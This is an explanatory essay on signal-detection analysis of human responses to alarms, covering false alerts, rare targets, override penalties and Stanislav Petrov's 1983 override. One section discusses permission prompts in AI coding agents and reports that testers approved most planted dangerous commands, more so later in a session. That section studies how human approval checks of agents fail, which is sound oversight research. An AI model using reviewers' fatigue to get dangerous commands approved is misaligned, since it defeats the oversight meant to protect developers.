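Matching is a poor strategy if all alerts look the same. When 25% of alerts are true, matching treats 62.5% of them correctly, compared with 75% for ignoring them all. Even with unequal costs, the best policy is to respond to every alert or to none. The table gives the cost of 1,085 alerts from the robot's alarm to a worker who cannot see the robot.

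| Worker's policy | Worker's cost without the penalty | Worker's cost with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to every alert | 4,950 | 49,500 |
| Respond to 9% of alerts | about 9,100 | about 13,000 |
| Ignore every alert | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, describe an experiment in which people responded to alarms while doing a demanding main task. Most adjusted their response rate to the alarm's reliability, but some responded to every alarm and one responded to none. In another study they cite, 10% of participants took an all-or-none approach, saying that it left them the most attention for the main task. An organisation that looks only at the average response rate can therefore miss a few people who never respond.

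### Compliance and reliance

Acting when an alarm sounds is called compliance, and not acting when it is silent is called reliance. Meyer proposed the distinction in 2001 because the alarm's two kinds of error should affect different behaviour. False alerts make an alert less informative, so they should reduce compliance. Missed faults make silence less informative, so they should reduce reliance and make people watch the process more closely.

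Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance and reliance as shifts in the threshold, c, from its value when the same person worked unaided. Compliance was the fall in c after a red cue, and reliance was the rise in c after a green one. Eighty students sorted simulated products into good and faulty with an aid whose cues were right either 90% or 70% of the time. Students relied too little on the 90% aid, and telling them after each decision whether they had been right improved their use of it.

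Students also used the weaker aid, which was less sensitive than they were. Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse, but that is debatable because a less sensitive aid still adds information if its errors are independent of the operator's. Human sensitivity was about 1.65 in a pretest. An ideal operator at that level would move the threshold by about half a standard deviation after each cue from the weaker aid, compared with 1.3 for the better one, so only a shift larger than about half a standard deviation would be misuse of the weaker aid.

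Operators may respond slowly to an alert, or not at all, for several reasons that affect the data differently. A higher threshold for responding leaves d′ unchanged, whereas lost attention lowers it. Frequent interruptions harm the operator's other work. An operator who checks each alert before acting will be slower but may be just as accurate.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, collected enough measures to separate some of these. Thirty-two students did a continuous tracking task with a joystick while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key if the needle left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect alarm. In the false-alert group, the alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. In the missed-failure group, the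 alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alerts | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure when the alarm sounded | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| True alerts acted on | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
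| False alerts acted on | – | – | 35% | – |

False alerts made people take about four times as long to respond to a true one, but people still acted on 93% of true alerts. Dixon and colleagues interpret the delay as time spent double-checking the gauge. This would be sensible, since only 40 of the alarm's 72 alerts were true.

The false-alert group had a lower d′ mainly because its members acted on a third of the false alerts, not because they had a higher threshold. Dixon and colleagues found no significant difference in β between the groups. The groups' response rates imply a c of about −0.5 for the false-alert group and −0.1 for the perfect-alarm group, so people who received false alerts were, if anything, more willing to conclude that something was wrong. These estimates are rough, with only eight people in each group, but they don't fit the idea that operators had stopped believing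 the alarm.

The experiment also tested whether false alerts harm reliance. The alarm in the false-alert group never missed a failure, so participants could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their tracking error before any alert or failure was 243, compared with 131 or less in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alerts reduce reliance as well as compliance, perhaps because people stop trusting an obviously faulty alarm altogether.

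Participants may instead have been preparing for the alarm. It sounded in nine trials out of ten, within 5 to 12 seconds of the start, so it made sense to look at the gauge early. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that preparation should have made responses faster, and they were slower. However, the needle kept moving, so an early reading might have been out of date by the time the alarm sounded. Tracking performance clearly got worse, but it is less clear that participants had stopped trusting the alarm's silence.

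Lower compliance doesn't always harm performance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The alarm was right 75% of the time in both experiments, but it gave as many false alerts as misses in the first and four times as many in the second. Pilots complied less with the second alarm but detected conflicts more accurately and tracked better.

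The second alarm missed fewer conflicts, so pilots had more reason to trust it when it was silent and could keep their attention on flying. Its predictive value was only slightly lower, at 72% compared with 78%. Pilots who waited before responding also had better evidence, because an aircraft's course becomes easier to judge as it approaches. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the alarm with false alerts had no fewer misses than the perfect alarm, and the gauge became no easier to read with time. Whether false alerts are harmful therefore depends on how much they reduce misses and whether the operator has time to check.

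### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have much more at stake than students in a laboratory, and their alarms are often false. Their conflict alert warns them when two aircraft are likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to examine 497 of these alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they established whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long this took and whether the aircraft came too close.

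Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. If false alerts had taught controllers to ignore the alarm, facilities with more false alerts should have had more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Wickens and colleagues found no such association, nor more cases of aircraft coming too close together at these facilities, and concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent. Controllers had often acted before the alarm sounded.

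These early actions suggest why false alerts did so little harm. Controllers watch the traffic on radar and know where each aircraft is going, so they have strong evidence of their own. A drop in an alarm's predictive value, like a penalty, moves the threshold further when the operator's own evidence is weak. The table shows this effect for two hypothetical operators, both with a cost ratio of 0.5.

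| Operator's own d′ | True conflicts acted on when 53% of alerts are true | True conflicts acted on when 20% of alerts are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 42% |
| 4 | 99% | 97% |

An operator whose own evidence is weak depends on the alarm and performs much worse when it deteriorates, while one with strong evidence hardly needs it. A controller's cost ratio is probably also well below 0.5, since a needless course change wastes some time and fuel but a missed conflict could lead to a collision. A ratio that low would make controllers respond even to alerts that are usually false.

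The study is also harder to interpret because controllers have independent evidence from radar. If a controller has already turned an aircraft when the alert sounds, the turn doesn't show that the controller trusts the alarm. The result shows that false alerts did not make controllers less likely to deal with real conflicts, which is the practical concern, but controllers might have been ignoring the alarm and relying on the radar. Five facilities are also few for detecting an association, and comparing them would miss any loss of response that was equally large at all five.

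Another study of air traffic alarms suggests that unnecessary alerts can be even more common. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were unnecessary in en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figures were 91% and 61%.

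*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. Ignoring an unnecessary alert is correct, so this finding does not by itself show a cry-wolf effect. Friedman-Berg and colleagues estimated how many alerts were unnecessary partly from whether and when controllers responded, so using those estimates to show that controllers wrongly ignore alerts would be circular. Testing for the effect requires first establishing which alerts were true, as Wickens and colleagues did. Distrust of alerts may also save an operator from a serious mistake, as it did for Petrov in 1983.

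### Drivers after a single false alert

Drivers usually know much less about an alarm than controllers do, so each experience can change their opinion of it a lot. Weibull and colleagues tested 80 drivers in a simulator with an in-car alert that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. Each driver received three alerts over about half an hour. Half the drivers received a true alert followed by a false one, and the other half received the false one first. The third alert was true for everyone. The researchers measured how long each driver held up the emergency vehicle.

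| Alerts received before this one | Average delay to the emergency vehicle |
|---|---|
| None | 1.58 seconds |
| One false | 8.45 seconds |
| One true, then one false | 3.6 seconds |
| One false, then one true | 3.95 seconds |

A single false alert added nearly seven seconds to the delay at the next true alert. By the third alert, the order of the first two made no significant difference.

This pattern is roughly what a rational learner would produce. Suppose drivers start with no idea how reliable the alert is and consider every predictive value equally likely. They should then give the first alert a one-half probability of being true. After one false alert the probability falls to one-third, and after one true and one false it returns to one-half, whichever came first. The drivers' delays fit this order, although the third alert still produced somewhat longer delays than a true first alert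 did. Learning could therefore explain the large initial effect without any special fatigue or annoyance with false alerts. The same reasoning suggests that drivers with longer experience of a reliable system would react much less to one mistake.

Weibull and colleagues cite two studies of collision warnings in which drivers behaved no differently when a few alerts were false but complied less when most were. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, note that false alerts reduce responses in many experiments, but that drivers in some simulator studies braked sooner with an imperfect warning than with none, even when more than 20% of warnings were false. These findings are compatible, since an alarm can become less effective and still be better than no alarm.

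Song and Wolfe also tested badly timed warnings. Forty-six young drivers watched dashcam videos and reported whether a hazard was on the left or the right. They responded faster with beeps, whether the beep came half a second before the hazard began or a tenth of a second after. The earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points compared with a block of trials without beeps. Every video in this experiment contained a hazard, so the results show that drivers tolerate poor timing, but not how they respond to a warning when there is no hazard.

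### Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Many AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, create a similar problem by asking very often for permission to run a command. Approval is correct if the command is safe and a missed override if it is dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

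The 97% figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are probably safe. A prompt that appears for safe and dangerous commands alike has a d′ of zero. It doesn't change the probability that a command is dangerous, so a user should approve unless the command itself looks wrong. Users may reject plans more often simply because plans are more often unsatisfactory.

A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. They rejected about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

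If testers rejected 3% of safe commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, their d′ would be only about 0.8. That is very low for commands that anyone who read them should have recognised as dangerous, so inattention is a more likely explanation than a deliberate demand for stronger evidence. If d′ stayed the same, the drop from 17% to 5% would correspond to a threshold shift of 0.7 standard deviations, but testers who had stopped reading the prompts would produce the same drop.

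The test may exaggerate the problem, since testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also published the results to promote an automated check that replaces most prompts, so it had an interest in human review performing badly. Even so, the result shows how asking users to approve more commands can weaken oversight, because each prompt for a safe command uses some of the attention they need for dangerous ones.

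### When a penalty meets a record of false alerts

In the formula for β after an alert, a penalty raises C(needless), and false alerts raise F(alarm). The formula multiplies these two terms, so penalties and false alerts each make the other more damaging. In the table, faults again occur in 1% of cycles and the alarm catches 95% of them, but it also sounds in either 1% or 10% of fault-free cycles.

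| False-alert rate | Cost ratio | β after an alert | Faults stopped after an alert (d′ = 2) | Faults stopped after an alert (d′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.052 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.52 | 91% | 88% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 91% | 88% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.2 | 57% | 12% |

A worker with a d′ of 1 copes fairly well with either the penalty or the false alerts alone, but ignores seven out of eight true alerts when both are present. An organisation that tested each change separately would have little warning of this. The formula uses the worker's own estimate of the false-alert rate, so a worker who overestimates the rate after a chance run of false alerts will behave as if the alarm were less reliable than it is.

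The calculation also assumes, as Meyer and Kuchar do, that the costs of errors don't depend on whether the alarm has sounded. This may be wrong if the factory logs every alert, because a worker who misses a fault after an alert has ignored a recorded warning, just as the radiologist in the mock malpractice cases had dismissed a correct flag. If that doubles the worker's cost of a missed fault, β after an alert falls by half. But jurors stopped treating the dismissed flag as an aggravating factor when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false. A record of false alerts can therefore raise the threshold both by making an alert weaker evidence of a fault and by giving the worker an excuse for ignoring it.

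The second and third rows of the table are identical, so a manager who knows only how often workers respond to true alerts can't tell whether to fix the alarm or remove the penalty. Workers' behaviour when the alarm is silent could help the manager decide. Increasing the false-alert rate from 1% to 10% lowers β after silence by about 9%, whereas the penalty raises it tenfold. Workers with a d′ of 2 and a bad alarm would stop about 11% of the faults that the alarm misses, while penalised workers would stop about 1%. However, the alarm misses only 5 faults in 10,000 cycles, so the manager would wait a long time for an answer.

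## Rare failures and missing feedback

Rare faults directly raise the threshold and make it hard for workers and managers to find out that it is too high. A worker who stops a faulty cycle may also never learn that the stop was needed.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that participants in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

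If sensitivity stayed the same, the increase in misses from 7% to 30% means the threshold rose by about 0.95 standard deviations. That is less than accuracy alone would justify. If the false alarm rate was also 7% when targets were common, d′ was about 3, and the most accurate threshold at 1% prevalence would be 1.5 standard deviations higher. Being less willing to report rare targets is therefore reasonable if misses and false alarms are equally harmful, but they aren't in cancer screening.

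*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches at low prevalence (1–30%) and medium prevalence (40–60%). People's thresholds were 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These standard deviations describe how much participants differ from one another, so the 1.80 isn't comparable with shifts measured on the evidence scale. The difference in d′ was only 0.13 and could easily be zero. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

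The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Smaller studies reported larger threshold shifts, which may reflect publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying effects.

A higher threshold can also hide a change in how long people search. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the threshold and the time people took to answer "absent" both changed with prevalence, while d′ did not. They concluded that rarity changes how much evidence people need to call an item a target and how soon they stop searching. Someone who stops early examines fewer items of every kind, which reduces both hits and false alarms, much as a higher threshold would. Removing a penalty for false alarms might not help a worker who misses targets because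 they stop searching too early.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. Lapses of attention could raise the measured threshold. Suppose a person normally has 90% hits and 10% false alarms, but stops paying attention on a fifth of trials and always answers "absent" on those. Then c rises by about 0.4, but d′ falls by about 0.6. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in d′, so lapses probably don't explain most of the effect across studies.

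### Radiologists and very rare targets

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study. Adding known cases to ordinary work can also be used to measure an operator's threshold. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the error rates.

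| | In the clinic (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Many of the missed cancers were visible. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 that radiologists had missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The threshold was about 0.4 standard deviations higher in the clinic, but d′ was lower by about the same amount, so these results are weaker evidence of a pure threshold shift than the laboratory results. With only 50 cancers, the difference in d′ could be due to chance, as could the difference in false alarms. The two settings also differed in ways other than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and higher motivation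 would have made misses less common there.

Machines can fail in many ways, each much rarer than failure in general. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied this kind of rarity using millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Of 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had far less practice at recognising the rarest items, so part of the gap may be poor sensitivity. A supervisor who has never seen a particular fault may likewise be poor at recognising it.

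### What computer aids do to rare targets

A computer aid can make rare targets easier to find, but its errors on those targets are even rarer than the targets. Kunar trained students to look for cancers in mammograms and gave them an aid that drew a red box around suspicious areas. Each condition had 1,000 images, 100 of them with a cancer. The aid correctly marked 60 of the cancers, put the box in the wrong place for 20 and drew no box for the other 20. It also marked 225 of the 900 healthy images.

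Students missed fewer cancers when the aid marked them correctly, but missed many when the box was in the wrong place or absent. Their thresholds were highest when there was no box. Kunar attributes this pattern to over-reliance on the aid, but some of that reliance is justified, because only 20 of the 695 images without a box contained a cancer. The absence of a box lowers the probability of cancer from 10% to 2.9% and should raise β by a factor of 3.75. A better aid that left only five cancers unmarked would lower the probability to 0.7%. Students would then have even more reason to assume that an unmarked image is clear, so improving an aid can make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

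The timing of the aid mattered too. In the first experiment, the box either appeared with the image or was available on request after an initial answer. When it was optional, students asked for it on only 34% of trials, missed 32% of cancers, and had a false alarm rate of 17%. When it appeared automatically, they missed 26% of cancers and had a false alarm rate of 30%. In the second experiment, students missed fewer cancers when the box always appeared after their initial answer than when it appeared immediately, and they did not raise more false alarms.

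The participants were students with brief training, and Kunar discarded 14% of the responses in the first experiment as too fast or too slow. The experiments also used a prevalence of 10%, well above the rate in cancer screening.

### Feedback can raise a threshold

When a threshold is already too high, feedback in search experiments usually raises it further. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right than when they received no feedback.

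Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback changes how people respond when a target becomes rarer. People judged whether dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue. After 200 trials, the share of dots from the blue half of the scale fell from 50% to 10%. People then became less willing to call a dot blue if they received feedback, and more willing if they didn't. Sensitivity hardly changed in either condition.

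Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they say "blue" and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice their errors. When blue dots are rare, most of those errors are false alarms, so people try to avoid them. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. Another 98 people, who received no feedback, made more false alarms when targets were rare but showed no reliable change in misses.

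The experiment by Lyu and colleagues also gives some evidence that a high threshold persists. Every participant did the task both with and without feedback. Those who had feedback first seemed to keep their cautious threshold after it stopped, even though half of the dots were blue again at the start of the second part. The same happened in a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes. Both experiments were short, so they don't show whether a threshold would persist for months at work.

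Thresholds for reporting rare targets are also hard to lower deliberately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The paper reports that only one of them, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection of rare targets, and that it also increased false alarms.

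Even inaccurate feedback can move a threshold. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* reports that people in an experiment found more rare targets after researchers exaggerated how many they had missed. The article suggests that people try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms, which amounts to probability matching. If an organisation exaggerated the number of needless overrides, operators would presumably override less.

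### Overrides that remove their own evidence

The search experiments gave feedback on every decision or on none. A worker supervising a robot often gets feedback on only some decisions, depending on what they decided. If the worker lets a faulty cycle run, the fault may become obvious. If the worker stops the robot in time, nothing goes wrong, and the faulty cycle may look just like a sound one that the worker stopped needlessly.

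Psychologists use the term selective feedback when people see the outcomes of only some of their decisions. Einhorn and Hogarth discussed it in 1978 with examples such as hiring. An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, and can therefore remain confident in a poor selection method.

Selective feedback doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues found in 2007 that it did not impair performance in a laboratory task. People seemed to fill in the missing outcomes from their general knowledge of the task.

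The effect of missing feedback on a supervisor's threshold depends on what they assume would have happened in the cycles they stopped. If a robot is about to go wrong in 5% of 1,000 cycles, the worker with a d′ of 2 and the factory's costs makes 42 needed stops and 157 needless ones, and lets about eight faults through. If the worker assumed that every stop had been needed, they would estimate the fault rate at 21% and stop the robot even more often. If they assumed that no stop had been needed, they would estimate it at 0.8% and raise β from 0.95 to 6.5.

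More faults would then get through, and the worker would raise the estimate. If the worker kept assuming that every stop was needless, β would settle at about 3, and the worker would catch 67% of the faults instead of 85%. Learning about misses therefore limits the damage, but if the worker heard about only a tenth of them, β would settle at about 15, and the worker would catch 36%. A worker who misreads their own record can therefore keep a harmfully high threshold even when needless stops carry no penalty.

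Bail decisions also lack feedback, but only for defendants who are jailed, so a judge who learned only from visible mistakes would become too ready to jail people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed new methods to measure the accuracy of overrides despite the missing outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they report that most judges' overrides were no better than random. They also found suggestive evidence that the judges whose overrides beat the algorithm made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

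### When an organisation punishes needed overrides

The missing evidence also affects anyone who evaluates the operator. If an organisation treats an override as needless unless someone can prove otherwise, it will sometimes punish operators for correct overrides. The effect on the best threshold is derived from the expected-value rule, not from experiments.

Let L be the operator's personal cost when the organisation judges an override needless, and M the operator's personal cost of a missed override. Suppose that the organisation recognises every needless override as such, but also punishes a share q of needed overrides because nobody can prove they were needed. A needed override then has an expected value of −qL to the operator instead of zero. A missed override has a value of −M, so the benefit of overriding a faulty machine falls from M to M − qL. If this benefit is still positive,

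β = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × L / (M − qL).

In the 5% example, the penalised worker has an L of 50 and an M of 100. If the organisation punishes 60% of needed overrides, the benefit of a needed override falls from 100 to 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 70. β rises from 9.5 to 19 × 50/70, or about 13.6. The worker now has to be 42% sure of a fault before stopping the robot, up from 33%.

If a miss costs the worker only 10, the benefit of stopping a robot that is certainly about to go wrong is 10 − 30 = −20, because stopping it costs the worker an average of 30 and letting it run costs 10. The worker's strictly best policy is then never to override, however strong the evidence. The table shows how quickly this happens when L is 50 and d′ is 2.

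| Share of needed overrides punished (q) | β when a miss costs the worker 100 | Faults caught | β when a miss costs the worker 10 | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 45% | 95 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 44% | 190 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 10.6 | 43% | Never override | 0% |
| 0.6 | 13.6 | 38% | Never override | 0% |
| 1 | 19 | 32% | Never override | 0% |

In general, overriding is never worthwhile for the operator when

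qL ≥ M,

that is, when q times the penalty is at least the operator's cost of a miss. If the two are exactly equal, an operator who is certain of a fault has nothing to gain or lose by overriding, and one with any doubt should let the machine run. At q = 1 the organisation punishes every override, as in the flat charge that McLaughlin and Spiess consider.

M includes the operator's concern for anyone the fault might harm, as well as any formal punishment for missing it. A conscientious operator may therefore keep overriding under rules that would stop a purely self-interested one. The condition also explains why punishing correct overrides does little harm in the left half of the table. With an L of 50 and an M of 100, an operator who is certain of a fault would still do better to override, even if every correct override were punished.

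The penalty studies described earlier don't provide an estimate of q, which depends on how many needed overrides can't be proven necessary and on how evaluators treat those cases. When a judge jails someone against advice, nobody can prove that the decision prevented a crime, but q is still zero if nobody punishes the judge for it. In the bonus experiment, managers paid less for overrides even when the overrides had visibly improved the outcome, so q can be above zero even when proof is available.

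Evaluators also judge decisions partly by their outcomes. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, supervisors scored identical reasoning by trainee doctors about one point lower out of ten when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. After a successful override, the only visible outcome may be the delay, so evaluators may punish the decision unfairly. This evidence doesn't show how often that happens.

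On an assembly line, an engineer might be able to tell whether a stop was needed by inspecting the part and the position of the arm. For the worker whose personal cost of a miss is 10, pressing the button could be worthwhile only if the factory recognised more than 80% of needed stops. Even if it recognised 90%, the worker would need to be about 91% sure of a fault to justify pressing it.

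## Stanislav Petrov and the false missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and told his superiors so. He was right, although he had no proof at the time. The army later reprimanded him over his paperwork. An operator who may be punished for a correct override needs a strong reason to make one. Petrov's reason was that warnings of nuclear attack are nearly always false, and passing this one on might have helped to start a war.

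### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was a lieutenant colonel at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow for the Oko ("eye") early-warning satellites. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders at most 15 minutes to respond. The satellites looked for the hot exhaust of missiles soon after launch and could extend the warning to about 30 minutes.

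Oko was new and unreliable. The Soviet Union formally accepted it for service only in December 1982, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Computers processed the satellite data and raised the alarm automatically, but operators could also look at the sensor picture.

Petrov described the night in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch", with the reliability of the alert rated "highest". About a minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed to "missile strike". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, according to Podvig, but the operators watching the satellite picture saw no missiles. Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a system malfunction. When nothing had exploded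 23 minutes later, he knew he had been right.

Forden and colleagues think reflected sunlight caused the false alarm. Oko's satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. That night, a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the sun. High clouds could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite, and as different clouds caught the light, the computer would have counted more launches. They call this explanation a guess, but it is consistent with their account of the next year, when they believe the Soviet Union began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle. It is also consistent with the official investigation's finding, which Podvig summarises as a software error in difficult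 lighting.

### Conflicting accounts of what Petrov reported

Witnesses and later writers disagree about whether the alarm went up the chain of command and whether Petrov obeyed his orders. *Зона ответственности* (Поздеев, 2019), a Russian book about the Soviet missile-defence forces, includes accounts from two of his superiors: Yuri Votintsev, the general who commanded those forces, and Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded Petrov's unit. The most sceptical account is *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by PIR Center, a Russian research institute.

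| Account | Did the alarm reach higher command? | What did Petrov do? | Did he follow orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | No | Reported a malfunction | No |
| Votintsev | No | Kept the false information from going up | – |
| Sobinov | Yes | Reported that the alarm was false | Yes |
| Forden and colleagues | Possibly, automatically | Took no action on the warning | His centre had the job of validating warnings |
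| Podvig | Yes, automatically | Reported that the alarm was false | – |
| PIR Center | – | Reported that the alarm was false | No, because analysis was a higher centre's job |

Sobinov's version, in which the computer sent the alarm up automatically, is the most plausible. He arrived at the command post soon after Petrov's report, and Podvig reaches the same conclusion, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's 2006 interview with Petrov. Votintsev dates the incident to July and describes a false report of a mass launch, while Sobinov describes launches of single missiles. The BBC article first states that Petrov decided not to report the launches and later describes his call to headquarters. These statements can both be true if he called to say the alarm was false.

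If the alarm had already gone up the chain of command, Petrov could not override it by doing nothing, as a nurse can when a monitor beeps. He had to contradict it, because the computer's report would have stood if he had said nothing.

Accounts also differ on how long Petrov waited before calling his command. He told the BBC that he sat frozen for a few seconds after the first siren. In an interview with the news agency TASS, quoted by PIR Center, he said he called two minutes later, but PIR Center notes that a film in which he played himself shows him hesitating until the last moment. If he called two minutes after the first siren, he may not yet have known that the computer would report only five missiles.

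The disagreement about orders is harder to settle. Petrov told the BBC that the protocol required him to decide from the computer readouts, and that the operators who saw no missiles were only a support service. PIR Center maintains that he had to report any alarm to a centre that would compare it with other sensors. Sobinov recalls telling Votintsev that night that Petrov had acted correctly under the Instruction, but a commander has an interest in reporting that his unit followed the rules. A duty officer could have complied with all these rules by passing on the alarm with his opinion that it was false, which is close to what Sobinov describes.

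### How likely the warning was to be false

In this case the "signal" is a false warning, and the override is to reject it. Suppose false warnings come once a year, real attacks come once a century, and every real attack sets off a warning. In a century there would be 100 false warnings and one true one, so the probability that a given warning is false would be 100/101, or about 99%.

The recorded incidents suggest that one false warning a year is a reasonable order of magnitude. Forden and colleagues describe how, on 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at the US warning centre in Cheyenne Mountain, and missile crews received word of a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused two more false warnings in the United States within a week. Podvig reports similar errors on the Soviet side. In January 1978, the commander of a radar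 site in the Far East ran a training programme for a visiting official without telling his superiors, and the system reported an attack from China. In March 1979, a Soviet computer treated an American missile trajectory used for calibration as a real attack.

The 1983 alarm brings the number of known false warnings in the two countries from 1978 to 1983 to six, or one per country every two years. The true number must be higher, since Podvig describes the Soviet record as fragmentary and notes that alarms reached the General Staff's command post fairly regularly, though most of those were presumably less serious than Petrov's.

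The rate of real attacks is much harder to estimate because there have been none. If attacks came once a decade on average, the chance of having none in the 34 years between the first Soviet atomic test and 1983 would have been about 3%. At once a century, it would have been about 71%. The record therefore fits the lower rate better, but it can't show how high the risk was in the autumn of 1983.

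Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in the autumn of 1983 senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of a NATO exercise. From 1981, the KGB's main objective was not to miss preparations for such an attack. An officer who shared this fear would have considered the warning more likely to be true from the start.

Most of Petrov's other evidence suggested that the warning was false. He believed that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. Podvig adds that false alarms were familiar and that the system's reliability was still in question. The table shows how an ideal observer would combine these considerations. The factors are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

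| Consideration | Effect on the odds that the warning is false | Resulting odds | Probability that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rates | – | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| Real attack ten times likelier in 1983 | divided by 10 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| New system gives five times as many false warnings | multiplied by 5 | 50 to 1 | 98.0% |
| Only five missiles | multiplied by 10 | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |
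| Operators see no missiles | multiplied by 3 | 1,500 to 1 | 99.93% |
| Checks find no malfunction | divided by 2 | 750 to 1 | 99.87% |
| Computer rates the alert "highest" | divided by 2 | 375 to 1 | 99.7% |

The factor of 10 for the small attack assumes that half of all false warnings, but only one real attack in 20, would appear to involve so few missiles. If the computer had reported a mass launch, as Votintsev remembers, this factor would not apply and the final odds would be at most 37.5 to 1.

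The table omits the fact that ground radars had detected nothing, because this was weak evidence when Petrov made his decision. The radars would not have detected real warheads until about 15 minutes after the satellites detected the launch, so they would have shown nothing in the first few minutes whether or not the attack was real. The lack of radar detections became strong evidence only later, when real warheads should have been in view.

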